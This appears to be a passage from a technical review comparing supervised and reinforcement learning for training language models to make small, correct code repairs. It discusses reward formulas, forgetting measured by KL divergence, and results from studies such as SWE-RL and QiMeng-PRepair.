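Supervised training on the reference repairs taught the model to undo particular kinds of fault. The model did well on familiar faults but failed on more than half of the new ones. Its excess edit distance looks best, but that figure covers only the repairs that passed.

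A second version of the experiment put exactly one fault in each program to measure how much repair skill the model lost. The model fixed 74.5% of the programs with new fault types before training, 39.0% after supervised training on the reference repairs, and 75.3% after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning was the only method that didn't lower the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems that require writing new programs. Its gain of 0.6 points is too small to count as an improvement.

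### A reward for correct, small repairs

The reinforcement learning in this experiment scored each repair M with the formula

r(M) = 0.1 − e(M) if the repair passes the tests, and −0.2 if it fails

where e(M) is the excess edit distance, the measure of how much more the model changed than the reference repair did. A passing repair as small as the reference earns 0.1. One with an excess of 0.05 earns 0.05. At an excess of 0.3, a correct repair earns −0.2, the same as a failed one, and a still larger correct repair earns less than a failure.

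When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only correctness, using the pass-or-fail check, the model fixed 73.5% of the new faults with an average excess of 0.189, compared with 78.2% and 0.050 under the full reward. Adding a penalty for cognitive complexity gave worse results than the full reward on both measures.

The training also led to smaller repairs on real Java bugs, although the model had practised only on planted faults in Python. On Defects4J, a collection of past bugs from Java projects, the 4-billion-weight model's average repair shrank from 51.9 changed tokens to 35.3. Its pass rate hardly changed (7.4% before and 7.0% after), but both rates are too low to show much about whether it kept its ability to repair real code.

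### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues found the same difference outside code editing. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. With reinforcement learning, the model improved at the new task while its scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task, but scores on the unrelated benchmarks fell sharply.

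Their explanation concerns how far training moves the model's answers from the original ones. They measure this with the KL divergence. For a prompt with possible answers y, to which the original model gives probability p(y) and the trained model q(y),

KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

Suppose a bug has two correct repairs, and the original model produces each with probability 0.5. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence from the original model is 0.02. If it shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51, although the model is equally likely to answer correctly in both cases. Supervised training can cause the larger shift by always showing the same repair. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to stay closer to the original model's behavior.

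In a small experiment with images of digits and clothes, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. With language models, it explained 71%. The researchers then built a supervised training set for the digit task with the smallest possible divergence, and the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. These results suggest that forgetting depends on how close the training answers are to the model's own. The experiment on small edits fits this explanation, because supervised training on the model's own repairs lowered its LiveCodeBench score less than half as much as training on the reference repairs.

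A developer can measure the divergence with only the editing examples, so it is an easy way to get an early warning. It doesn't identify which ability has declined, so it can't replace the before-and-after tests.

### Rewarding resemblance to a known fix

Running tests on thousands of real projects is expensive. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided running them by rewarding a model for changes similar to the fix that a project's programmers had made. A reply in the wrong format scored −1, and any other reply scored from 0 to 1 depending on how closely its changes matched the real ones. They trained Llama-3.3-70B this way and compared it with a supervised version, whose training data combined edits with general coding and conversation data to protect its other skills.

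| Test | Original | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (using code libraries) | 28.4% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 61.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| MMLU | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

The two MATH rows score the same mathematics problems under a strict and a lenient rule. Under the strict rule, the model seems to have lost nine points after supervised training. The lenient rule also accepts answers in another common format, and under it the model didn't get worse. About a quarter of the supervised model's correct answers were in that other format, compared with about a tenth of the original model's. The gain from reinforcement learning also shrinks, from 10.5 points under the strict rule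 to 2.8 under the lenient one. A before-and-after test needs to separate a lost skill from a change in answer format, just as an editing benchmark should separate wrong edits from malformed ones.

The differences on HumanEval+ are small too. Supervised training lost five problems and reinforcement learning gained six, both within noise.

Rewarding similarity to the real fix has the same weakness as scoring with DiffBLEU, because a correct fix that looks different gets little reward. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may discourage the model from exploring other solutions. Rewarding only exact matches worked worse, because the model almost never produced one and so got little guidance. The researchers evaluated the trained model with SWE-bench Verified's tests, so a flaw in the reward could slow its learning but couldn't directly raise its score.

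Part of the improvement in editing comes from better formatting. When Wei and colleagues supplied the right files and allowed one attempt, the original model solved 5.4% of the tasks and the trained model solved 34.8%. But only 12.2% of the original model's edits were in the correct format, compared with 95.6% of the trained model's.

Training on a very large amount of real code changes can still harm a model. Wei and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of project history. It solved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but they report, without giving figures, that its general abilities declined.

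### When correctness makes edits larger

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, show that reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's editing skill. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair code in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The table gives the share of repairs that passed, and the share that passed without changing more lines than the reference repair.

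| Training | Python, passes | Python, passes and is small | Verilog, passes | Verilog, passes and is small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward with edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding correctness alone raised both pass rates, but the model now rewrote programs that it used to repair with a small change.

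Their solution applies a size penalty only once the model is good at a particular repair. For each faulty program, the model writes eight repairs, and the reward is

1 − t × 0.05 × s for a correct repair, and 0 for a wrong one

Here t is 1 if at least 80% of the eight repairs are correct, and 0 otherwise. The term s runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the size of the edit relative to the other correct repairs. If seven of the eight are correct, a correct repair of average size earns 0.975. If only six are correct, all six earn 1, whatever their size.

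A correct repair therefore always scores above 0.95, while Zhu and colleagues' formula can rank a large correct repair below a failed one. The penalty needs no reference repair. Though small, it can still influence training because the method compares each repair with the others in its group of eight. When all eight are correct, their scores differ only because of edit size.

Ke and colleagues also tested each model on the language it hadn't trained on. The pass rate on Verilog repairs fell from 57.1% to 48.8% after the model trained on Python with a reward for correctness alone, but stayed stable when the reward included the edit penalty.

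In their Python results for the 3-billion-weight model, training with the edit penalty raised pass@1 from 53.8% to 79.1% but lowered pass@10 from 86.5% to 81.1%. The trained model was more reliable on a single attempt, but it solved fewer of the problems when given ten. Pass@1 does not show this loss, which matters to someone who generates many repairs and uses tests to pick one.

### Abilities that nobody tested

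The four studies that trained models to edit or repair code, and described the results in most detail, checked different things:

| Study | Editing or repair | Writing new code | Outside programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | five benchmarks | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | GSM8K, MMLU |
| Wei and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | HumanEval+, BigCodeBench | MATH, MMLU |
| Zhu and colleagues | planted faults, Defects4J | LiveCodeBench | none |
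| Ke and colleagues | HumanEvalFix, Verilog repairs | none | none |

None of these studies tested how well the model follows detailed instructions unrelated to code, or whether it still answers factual questions truthfully. Shenfeld and colleagues included benchmarks for both, IFEval and TruthfulQA, but didn't train their models on editing. The studies also didn't test whether the model can still explain code, hold a long conversation or refuse a request for malicious software. The tests of writing new code are all in Python, although NextCoder was trained on eight languages.

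The most relevant gap for small-edit training is the lack of a test for whether the model can still make large edits on request. A model trained to change as little as possible might do only part of the job when a user wants a class redesigned or a function split into five. LiveCodeBench can't test this because its tasks start without existing code, and the repair benchmarks can't because their bugs need only local changes. CanItEdit's problem about quarter-turns is closer to what such a test needs, because it requires consistent changes throughout a class. Testing the model on a set of refactoring requests before and after the training would show whether it had learned to avoid only needless changes or changes in general.
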